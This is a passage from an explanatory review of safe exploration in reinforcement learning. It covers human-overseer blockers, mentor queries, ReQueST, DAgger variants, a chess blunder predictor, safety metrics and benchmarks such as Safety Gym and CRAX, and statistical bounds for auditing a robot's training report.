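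Some of the errors came from the overseers, who had mislabelled some of the 20,000 training frames. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting the labels and retrained the blocker, and the average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The overseer can also come back to label new examples when the agent's behaviour changes, but that takes more of a person's time.

### How much human time it takes

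*Trial without Error* estimates the overseer's time with the formula

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophes the blocker has to see, and ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to about 4.4 hours.

ρ was small because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with such a careful agent, the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. A better agent can therefore make the blocker more expensive to train, because it produces fewer of the examples the blocker needs.

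Catastrophes that occur late in a task cause a similar problem. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent can die by walking off a ledge, and learning algorithms of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. The researchers estimated that a person would need at least a year to watch all those frames. At 0.8 seconds per frame, the rate for Pong, watching them would take two and a half years without a break. The researchers concluded that their version of the method would not scale even to other Atari games.

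They suggested several ways to reduce the time. An agent could seek out catastrophes early, while the overseer is there to block them, which lowers ρ. The overseer could also take a break whenever the agent is far from danger or in a region where the blocker has already proved reliable. But then something has to decide when to call the overseer back, without missing any new kind of catastrophe.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

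Plaut and colleagues leave that decision to the agent. Their agent works mostly alone and asks a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. The agent never has to try a dangerous action, and it learns only from the mentor's answers, not from rewards.

The agent decides whether to ask as follows:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm predicts which action the mentor would take.
2. The agent searches its stored answers for the most similar situation in which the mentor took that same action.
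3. If the distance to that situation is greater than a threshold ε, the agent asks, copies the mentor and stores the answer.
4. Otherwise, it takes the predicted action. On a few randomly chosen steps it asks anyway, and uses the answer to correct the learning algorithm.

The second step compares the new situation only with those in which the mentor took the proposed action. Suppose the delivery robot's algorithm proposes driving forward at a new junction. If the mentor turned left at a nearly identical junction, that is no evidence that driving forward is safe, so the robot asks the mentor.

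The threshold is ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features that describe a situation. Over a million steps with two features, ε is 0.01. If a difference of 1 between situations can change the risk by at most L = 5, a wrong action in a familiar situation adds at most 0.05 to the risk of catastrophe on that step. A lower ε would reduce this risk but increase the number of questions. That number has the same bound as the regret. Ignoring constants, an agent with ten features may ask on about half of a million steps.

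In general, the agent cannot ask many fewer questions than this, because small risks add up. Plaut and colleagues proved this in 2024 using a line divided into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe, but the agent cannot use what it learns in one section to tell which action is safe in another. The other action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle.

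Suppose there are 10,000 sections and L = 1, so that a wrong action causes a catastrophe with an average probability of 1 in 40,000. The agent takes a million steps at random points on the line and asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, and the agent guesses wrong half the time in those, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. The expected number of catastrophes is 11.25, and the chance of avoiding them all is about 1 in 77,000. A mentor who knew the safe actions would have caused no catastrophes.

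The proof assumes that the mentor's choices form an arbitrary pattern. If the mentor instead follows a simple rule, such as turning left whenever a sensor reads below some value, each answer also helps the agent predict what the mentor would do in other situations. The agent can then skip most of its questions and still be nearly as safe as the mentor. But the guarantee doesn't ensure that the agent is safer than the mentor, so it is worthless if the mentor is careless.

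Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. One of its steps requires a lot of computation, and the agent has to measure the distance between situations perfectly. In practice, this means detecting every unfamiliar situation, which they describe as a major open problem. The overseer in *Trial without Error* could notice a strange new position at the top of the screen, but a mentor would miss it unless the agent asked for help. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent recorded data at the start to reduce the number of questions.

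### Judging behaviour that never happened

Overseers and mentors both judge situations that the agent has reached. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed showing people imaginary situations instead. Their method, ReQueST, learns a model that predicts what follows each action. It then uses the model to generate short sequences of behaviour, and a user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. A group of neural networks learns to predict the reward from these labels.

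ReQueST generates four kinds of sequence:

- sequences on which the networks disagree most
- sequences with the highest predicted reward, which reveal bad behaviour that the networks wrongly rate as good
- sequences with the lowest predicted reward, which let the user check what the networks consider dangerous
- sequences that differ most from those the user has already labelled

The third kind is useful when catastrophes are rare. The program can generate falls, so the user doesn't have to watch 100,000 harmless frames to see one.

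A sequence can be informative but too strange for anyone to judge. ReQueST therefore maximises J + λ log p, where J measures how useful the sequence should be, p is its probability under the model, and λ sets the importance of realism. The most realistic sequences worked best in a car-racing game, but less realistic ones worked better in a simple navigation task, because the user needed to label places the agent would rarely reach from its starting point.

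That navigation task contained a trap. The agent started in the opposite corner during training and near the trap in the test. Agents that had learned only from labels on real trips had rarely encountered the trap, and 75% of their test runs failed. The networks trained with ReQueST correctly identified every unsafe state, and the agent never entered one.

Those figures make the result look more impressive than it is. Reddy and colleagues deliberately made the two starting points different, and they simulated the user with a program that had the correct answers. The model had also learned from random exploration, which can itself lead into unsafe states. They replied that a designer has to do this exploration only once and can reuse the model for many tasks, and that recordings of safe experts could replace it.

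In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz, Varma and colleagues followed that suggestion with real people. The agent had to collect three apples in a simulated 3D arena, one of them behind a gate, without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the arena as safely as they could, and a neural network learned from these 160 hours to predict the next images. People spent another 10 hours judging clips generated by the network, drawing a curve to show how good each moment was.

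Training this agent caused between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than training a standard algorithm. Most of the remaining falls were the contractors' own, and Rahtz and colleagues admit they hadn't tried very hard to prevent these. When they removed every recording with a fall and repeated the procedure, the finished agent was about as safe as before. It could learn to avoid the edge without an example of anyone falling off, because people had marked being close to the edge as bad.

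The agent ate two of the three apples on average. The standard algorithm lost 1 point for each fall, and raising the penalty to 5 or 10 points kept it from learning the task, the same problem that a penalty causes for the delivery robot in the mail room. Even with human judgement, the researchers still had to design some rewards by hand. The curves rewarded being near an apple, so the best strategy would have been to stand next to one forever, and the researchers had to add a bonus for making an apple disappear.

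ReQueST also can't show people a hazard that is missing from its model. If the contractors had never visited one side of the arena, the model's predictions of what was there would have been guesses, and people's feedback would have been based on those guesses.

### An expert who corrects a learner's mistakes

An expert can also teach an agent the right actions instead of only blocking the wrong ones. Plain imitation learning does this with recordings of the expert, but a small error can take the agent into a state the expert never visited. DAgger, described in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), collects the missing examples. The agent acts for itself, the expert labels every state the agent visits with the correct action, and the agent trains on the old and new examples together. The cycle then repeats.

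If the delivery robot drifts towards the top step, for example, the expert labels those positions "turn left". But in plain DAgger the robot carries out the learner's actions, so it may go over the edge before the expert can label anything.

SafeDAgger, introduced in 2016 for self-driving cars, adds a safety policy that decides when the expert should take over. A later variant, ThriftyDAgger, hands control to a person when a situation is new or risky enough. Rajendran and colleagues point out that these methods need access to an expert during training. Their own chess experiment uses a program as the expert.

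### A blunder predictor for chess

Oracle-Guided Soft Shielding (Rajendran and colleagues, March 2026) adds a second neural network, the blunder predictor, to the move predictor trained on 10,000 recorded games and 5,000 games against Stockfish. The blunder predictor serves as the blocker. It takes a position and a proposed move and estimates, from 0 to 1, the risk that the move is a blunder. Stockfish, the oracle, supplies its training examples.

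A centipawn is a hundredth of the value of a pawn. If a player is 50 centipawns ahead and their next move leaves them 70 behind, that move loses 120. Rajendran and colleagues count any move that loses at least 100 centipawns as a blunder, and one that loses less than 50 as good.

This definition is easy to apply but measures harm imperfectly. A move that cuts a nine-pawn lead to seven counts as a blunder, even though the player will almost certainly still win.

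For every blunder, the training data also include Stockfish's correction as an example of a safe move. Half of the training examples are therefore blunders, compared with only about a quarter of the move predictor's moves. The blunder predictor's output ranks moves by risk, but an output of 0.3 doesn't mean a 30% chance of a blunder.

#### Three rules for choosing a move

Rajendran and colleagues tested three ways of combining the two networks:

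- Action elimination takes the move predictor's favourite among the moves with a blunder risk of at most 0.3. If no move qualifies, it plays the overall favourite anyway.
- The top-K rule takes the move predictor's three or five favourites and plays the one with the lowest risk.
- The utility rule gives each move a score of α × confidence + (1 − α) × (1 − risk) and plays the one with the highest score.

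"Confidence" is the move predictor's rating of a move, and α sets how much confidence counts relative to safety. The table shows the scores of three invented moves with α = 0.6, the value used in the main experiment.

| Move | Confidence | Blunder risk | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 + 0.16 = 0.46 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 + 0.38 = 0.41 |

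The rule chooses B, a fairly promising move with a fairly low risk. With α = 0.9 it would choose A, and with α = 0.3 it would choose C. Action elimination would also choose B, because A exceeds the risk limit. If these were the three highest-scoring moves, the top-3 rule would choose C, although the move predictor gives it a low score.

All three rules are soft, meaning that the player can still make a move the blunder predictor rates as dangerous. In the experiment, a higher α produced more blunders but a smaller median loss per move. With α = 0.6, the median loss was 44 centipawns, compared with 28 for a player that always made the move predictor's top-ranked move. The utility rule thus avoided some large mistakes but made more small ones.

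#### Results over 100 games

After training, each method played 100 games against Stockfish. The SafeDAgger players had trained on Stockfish's corrections, but no player had its help during these games. The last column shows the average share of legal moves each method considered.

| Method | Blunders | Good moves | Moves considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random legal move | 36.8% | 42.5% | 100% |
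| Greedy: always the favourite | 26.3% | 56.7% | 9% |
| SafeDAgger, greedy | 24.5% | 63.2% | 11% |
| Action elimination | 24.1% | 60.4% | 34% |
| Utility rule | 24.3% | 54.0% | 12% |
| Least risky of the top 3 | 24.1% | 59.9% | 30% |
| SafeDAgger, random choice from the top 5 | 28.8% | 53.6% | 39% |
| Least risky of the top 5 | 25.3% | 59.8% | 41% |

Action elimination had the lowest blunder rate, but the difference from greedy SafeDAgger was not statistically significant, and SafeDAgger played more good moves. Even the improvement over the plain greedy player could be chance, because that player's 95% interval, 23.6% to 28.9%, includes the results of all three rules.

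The two top-5 methods differed significantly, at 25.3% and 28.8%. One picks a move at random from the five favourites, while the other picks the least risky of the five. The result therefore shows only that the blunder predictor is better than chance at choosing among five plausible moves, which is a low standard for a safety device.

Another tested method gives clearer evidence that the blunder predictor has learned something. It removed every move with a risk above 0.5 and chose at random from the rest, which reduced the blunder rate from 36.8% to 27.6%. The predictor therefore helps a player that moves at random a good deal, but adds little to one that already imitates strong play.

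#### Is this safe exploration?

Blunders still make up 24.1% of moves, so the chance of playing ten in a row without one is only about 6%. A blocker this unreliable could not be trusted to prevent a fall down a staircase.

The exploration ratio used by Rajendran and colleagues measures the share of moves considered, including moves the agent never tries. They use it to support their claim that their method stays safe while exploring more broadly. However, the top-5 rule compares five moves and always plays the same one in a given position, so the agent learns nothing new about the other four. A program that examined every legal move but always played the same one in a given position would have a perfect exploration ratio without exploring.

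The 100 test games also took place after training, so their blunder rates describe the finished players. For safe exploration, the number of blunders played during the 5,000 training games matters more. The paper calls Stockfish a safety filter that flagged blunders, but does not say whether Stockfish replaced the flagged moves or let the agent play them. If the agent made 40 moves per game and 26% of them were blunders, letting them stand would have meant about 52,000 blunders. Replacing them all would have kept every blunder off the board, but the agent would have needed an expert to check each move.

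In chess, either answer is acceptable, because a lost game does no damage and Stockfish can evaluate any position within moments. Few other fields have such an oracle. No program can reliably predict how much a treatment will worsen a patient's condition, and a human expert who judged 200,000 actions at 0.8 seconds each would need more than 44 hours. If a fast and reliable oracle exists, the designer can use it to check every action directly. A learned blocker makes extra errors, so it is worth using only if the oracle is too slow or too expensive to keep after training.

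## Measuring whether training was safe

The chess experiment's blunder rates describe only the finished players. Recording every violation from the first episode onward would also cover training, but the designer would still have to choose how to summarise the record, and every common measure omits some information.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Final-policy cost | Average cost per episode once training is over | All harm during training |
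| Total violations | Count of every violation from the first episode | How severe they were, and how much the agent did |
| Cost rate | Total cost divided by total steps | An early peak followed by a long safe period |
| Overshoot | Average cost above the budget during training | Harm that the budget allows |
| Worst episode | Highest cost of any single episode | How often bad episodes happen |
| Longest run of violations | Most unsafe steps in a row | A catastrophe that takes one step |

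Constraint violations by the final policy are the easiest measure to report and the least informative about exploration. In an experiment on automated tutors, *MC-CPO* (2026) compared an agent without constraints to one with a filter applied only during evaluation. The two behaved identically in training, and both ended up breaking the constraints in nearly every episode.

Ray and colleagues prefer the cost rate to a total because it allows comparisons between training runs of different lengths. They concede that the rate can hide early harm if training continues for much longer. If a robot falls 50 times in its first 1,000 trips and never again, its rate drops from 5% at that point to 0.05% after 100,000 trips. They also concede that a run with large swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one.

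Both the total and the rate depend on how much the agent does. On a simulated racing task, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) found that cost rose with the distance travelled and warned against reading its cost rankings as safety rankings. A car that hardly moves will look safe, so cost per kilometre would be a fairer comparison.

Overshoot can be calculated in two ways, which can give opposite answers. Suppose the budget is 25 and episodes alternate between costs of 45 and 5. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) adds up the differences from the budget, then replaces a negative total with zero. Episodes under the budget therefore offset those over it, and the overshoot here is zero. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) counts only the excess at each point in training, which gives an average overshoot of 10.

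### Runs of consecutive violations

A robot that strays into a forbidden zone for one second on eight occasions has the same total cost as one that stays there for eight seconds. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that the long stay is worse. It may do more harm, and it teaches the agent less about where the boundary lies. They propose a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC):

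1. Choose a part of training, such as the first third.
2. For each episode, find the longest run of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode.
3. Take the highest of these values in each rollout, the batch of episodes collected between policy updates.
4. Keep only the worst rollouts, such as the highest tenth.
5. Average the values that remain.

Suppose a rollout has three trips of 50 steps each, with longest runs of 2, 8 and 5 unsafe steps. These runs make up 0.04, 0.16 and 0.10 of their trips, and the rollout's value is the largest share, 0.16. If the first third of training has 20 rollouts and the two worst have values of 0.30 and 0.20, the EMCC for that third is their average, 0.25.

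Eckel and colleagues tested EMCC on a simple task in which an agent tries to get close to the centre of a forbidden circle without entering it. On the hardest version, CPO and WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11. WCSAC's final policy had almost no cost, while CPO's exceeded its cost limit. But in the last third of training, WCSAC's EMCC was 0.50 and CPO's was 0.20. CPO would therefore be the better choice for avoiding long violations during training, even though WCSAC produced the safer final policy.

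A low EMCC doesn't always indicate safety. Another algorithm learned to take the shortest route, which ran through the forbidden circle. It spent about 9 of its 50 steps inside on every trip, almost double the limit of 5, but its EMCC was about 0.19, the lowest in the later stages of training. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading the measure alongside the cost curve.

The number of episodes per rollout also affects the score. Suppose one episode in 100 has a value of 0.5 and the rest have 0. With one episode per rollout, the worst tenth consists of ten values that average 0.05. With ten episodes per rollout, the worst tenth is a single rollout with a value of 0.5. The second score is ten times the first, even though the agents behaved identically. Eckel and colleagues' algorithms used different rollout sizes, but on the circle task this favoured WCSAC, so it can't explain WCSAC's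 higher score.

A more basic flaw in the measure is that the delivery robot's fall down the stairs may count as one unsafe step in a trip of 1,000, which gives a value of 0.001.

### Safety Gym

OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019 to give researchers a common set of tests. The release post, *Safety Gym* (2019), predicted that people would eventually measure the safety of AI systems as routinely as their accuracy, and that governments could use such measures to set standards.

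Each test puts one of three simulated robots in a cluttered arena. Point moves on a flat plane, Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs. The robot has to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box to a target. It may have to avoid five kinds of object:

- hazards, which are circles on the ground that it must not enter
- vases, which it must not touch or move
- pillars, which are fixed obstacles
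- wrong buttons
- gremlins, which are moving objects

Three robots, three tasks and two levels of clutter make 18 constrained environments. Nine more have no dangers, so researchers can check whether an algorithm learns the task at all. The layout changes at random in every episode, which stops an agent from memorising one safe route.

Ray and colleagues set a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. They compared each algorithm with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard method that took no account of unsafe steps, and scaled the results so that PPO scored 1 on every measure. "Violation" in the table is how far the final policy's average number of unsafe steps per episode exceeded the limit. PPO-Lagrangian is PPO with an adjustable penalty for unsafe steps.

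| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

PPO-Lagrangian removed nearly all of PPO's excess cost but lost about three-quarters of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward, but its final policies still had 59% of PPO's excess cost. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that exceeds its cost budget below every agent that stays within it, so CPO's higher reward does not make up for its excess cost.

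PPO-Lagrangian's cost rate is much higher than its violation score because the cost rate includes all unsafe steps during training, while the violation score includes only the final policy's unsafe steps above the budget. In a hypothetical environment where PPO averages 125 unsafe steps per episode throughout training, 100 over the budget, PPO-Lagrangian's violation score of 0.026 would mean that its final policy is 2.6 steps over the budget. Its cost-rate score of 0.245 would mean an average of 30.6 unsafe steps per episode over the whole of training. Over 10,000 episodes, the length of training for the Point and Car robots, that would total 306,000 unsafe steps.

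The budget allows 250,000 of those steps. The other 56,000 come mostly from periods when the policy was over budget. Training can therefore do a great deal of harm even if the violation score is near zero, because the budget permits some harm and some happens earlier in training.

The averages also hide agents that were safe because they achieved nothing. On the six Doggo environments, PPO-Lagrangian had a violation score of 0.021 and a return of 0.0, compared with a return of 0.348 on the Point environments.

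### Results on newer benchmarks

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) extended Safety Gym with drones, robot arms and tasks such as chasing, which Safety Gym lacked. The most widely used successor is Safety-Gymnasium, also from 2023. In the tasks that *SB-TRPO* (2025) takes from Safety-Gymnasium, a violation can mean touching a hazard, moving it, leaving a safe region or breaking a speed limit, so readers have to check which of these an algorithm avoided.

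Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested policies from five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks, running each trained policy for 100 episodes. They averaged the cost of the worst ten episodes to estimate the conditional value at risk. This average was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget of 25. On one task, CPO's average cost per episode was 19, within the budget, but its worst ten episodes averaged 139.

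Stricter constraints didn't solve this on the navigation tasks with dense hazards, where four families of methods lost almost all their reward before the worst episodes came within the budget. But on two walking and running tasks, several methods brought the worst episodes within the budget and kept a high reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the results differ because of how often a policy can produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. Some of their navigation results come from only one or two training runs.

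*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reported no safety violations while a simulated car learned two tasks, in five training runs of each. Before every action, a filter simulated the car taking that action and then switching to a fallback policy. If the simulation didn't end in a safe stop, the fallback took over at once. The car earned at least as much reward as cars trained without the filter.

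Their theorem requires every episode to start in a safe state, the environment's behaviour to stay the same, and the filter to block unsafe actions and no others. A second filter, which used a neural network's estimate of danger instead of simulating ahead, allowed some violations. The published count of zero starts when the car begins learning its task, so it leaves out any violations from the earlier phase, when Oh and colleagues trained the fallback policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator.

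The CRAX benchmark runs on graphics processors and trains agents up to 200 times faster than comparable older benchmarks. It has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, making 24 combinations. PPO-Lagrangian's final policy met the budget in 96% of them but earned the highest safe reward in only two. A method called P3O, which increases its penalty when the policy exceeds the budget, met the budget in 71% and earned the highest safe reward in eight.

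Tomilin and colleagues then compared four methods during training on the easiest level. P3O had the largest overshoot on nearly every task where any method went over the budget. In a task where a humanoid had to walk below a speed limit, P3O's average overshoot was more than the entire budget. All four methods met the budget at the end of training on that task, but only FOCOPS, a successor to CPO, had stayed within it throughout, and it barely learned to walk.

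Tomilin and colleagues estimated overshoot by evaluating the policy at points during training. Ray and colleagues had recommended counting everything the agent does in training, because exploratory actions can cause harm that a separate evaluation misses.

### What a clean record proves

If each episode has the same risk p of a violation and the episodes are independent, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

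After 1,000 clean episodes, the risk could therefore still be as high as 0.3%. To bring the bound down to one in a million, a tester needs about 3 million clean episodes. If one accident happens in n episodes, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 4.7 million episodes to reach the same level.

The tester can't discard an accident and restart the count. A robot with a true risk of 0.3% per trip has a 5% chance of completing 1,000 trips without an accident. If the tester restarts the count after every accident and allows ten attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40%.

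#### When the policy keeps changing

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that even inference about a coin assumes a stable mechanism. A learning agent doesn't have one because each update changes its policy, so 1,000 training episodes may come from hundreds of different policies.

Suppose a robot has no risk of falling on its first 990 trips, and an update then raises the risk to 10% per trip. The chance that it completes the next ten trips without a fall is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If it does, the designer would have 1,000 trips without a fall and an upper bound of 0.3% on the risk per trip. That bound is correct for the average risk over the run, which is 0.1%, but far below the robot's current risk of 10%.

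The episodes may also depend on each other. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) treats this dependence as a central question for any statistical argument about safety-critical software. If the robot made its 1,000 trips on ten dry days, the tester has seen only ten days of weather. By the same calculation, up to 26% of days could be wet, and the robot might fall on every trip on those days.

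Freezing the policy before the test solves the first problem, but the result then applies only to the frozen policy. In a test of the training method's safety, each whole training run is one independent observation. Five runs without a violation give an upper bound of 45% on the chance that the next run has one. Bringing that bound below 5% takes 59 such runs. Ray and colleagues used three runs per environment and Oh and colleagues five per task, so a claim that such a method is safe has to rest mainly on the method's proof and assumptions.

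Average scores are also unreliable when they come from only a few runs. In CRAX, the 95% interval around a method's final score was about ±40% of the score with three runs and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three happened to have similar scores.

Conventional engineering has stricter standards for reusing a product on the strength of its record. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) cites a recommendation of a million hours of operation for the two highest safety levels, with even minor changes documented. For an agent that updates itself after every batch of trips, developers would have to document each update.

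### Auditing a training report

Suppose a manufacturer offers a delivery robot to a hospital with this invented report:

- "Our robot explored safely. It stayed within its safety budget throughout 20,000 training trips, with an average cost of 4.1 against a budget of 5."
- "A theorem guarantees with 95% probability that every policy used in training meets the budget."
- "The trained robot then completed 1,000 test trips without a fall. We used the data from these trips to improve it further before delivery."

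According to an appendix, each second within two metres of the stairs adds 1 to the cost and each fall adds 20. The average cost was 8 over the first 5,000 trips and 2.8 over the remaining 15,000. The first policy came from trips by an earlier prototype.

The auditor first has to establish which guarantee the manufacturer claims. Here the guarantee is a limit on expected cost, so it allows falls. The total cost of training was 82,000, which could mean anywhere from 0 to 4,100 falls, and the report doesn't say how many there were.

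The robot did not stay within its budget "throughout training." During the first quarter of training it averaged 3 over the budget, which is an average overshoot of 0.75 across the whole run, or 15% of the budget. The overall average of 4.1 is within the budget only because later trips were far enough below it to offset the early ones.

Those early costs also cast doubt on whether the theorem applies to this robot. If every policy had met the budget, an average of 8 over 5,000 trips would be very unlikely. This may be one of the 5% of cases in which the guarantee fails, but it is more likely that one of the theorem's assumptions is false. Such theorems usually require a starting policy that is already within the budget, and the report has no evidence that the prototype's policy was. The auditor should also ask whether the proof covers the robot's neural networks.

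The 1,000 test trips measure safety after training rather than during it. If the trips were independent, we can be 95% confident that the tested policy falls on fewer than 0.3% of trips. A hospital with 200 trips a day could still average up to 0.6 falls a day. The hospital also would not receive the tested policy, because the manufacturer changed it after the tests.

To judge the claim, the hospital needs several things that the report leaves out:

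- the number of falls on each training trip, including trips by the prototype
- the cost of the worst trips
- the number of training runs, including any that the manufacturer abandoned
- the floors, weather and crowds in the test
- a new test of the exact policy on delivery, with learning switched off

Without the first item, nobody outside the company can tell whether the robot explored safely. The hospital could use the last item to estimate how often the robot it is buying will fall. If the robot keeps learning in the hospital's corridors, that result will apply only until the first update.
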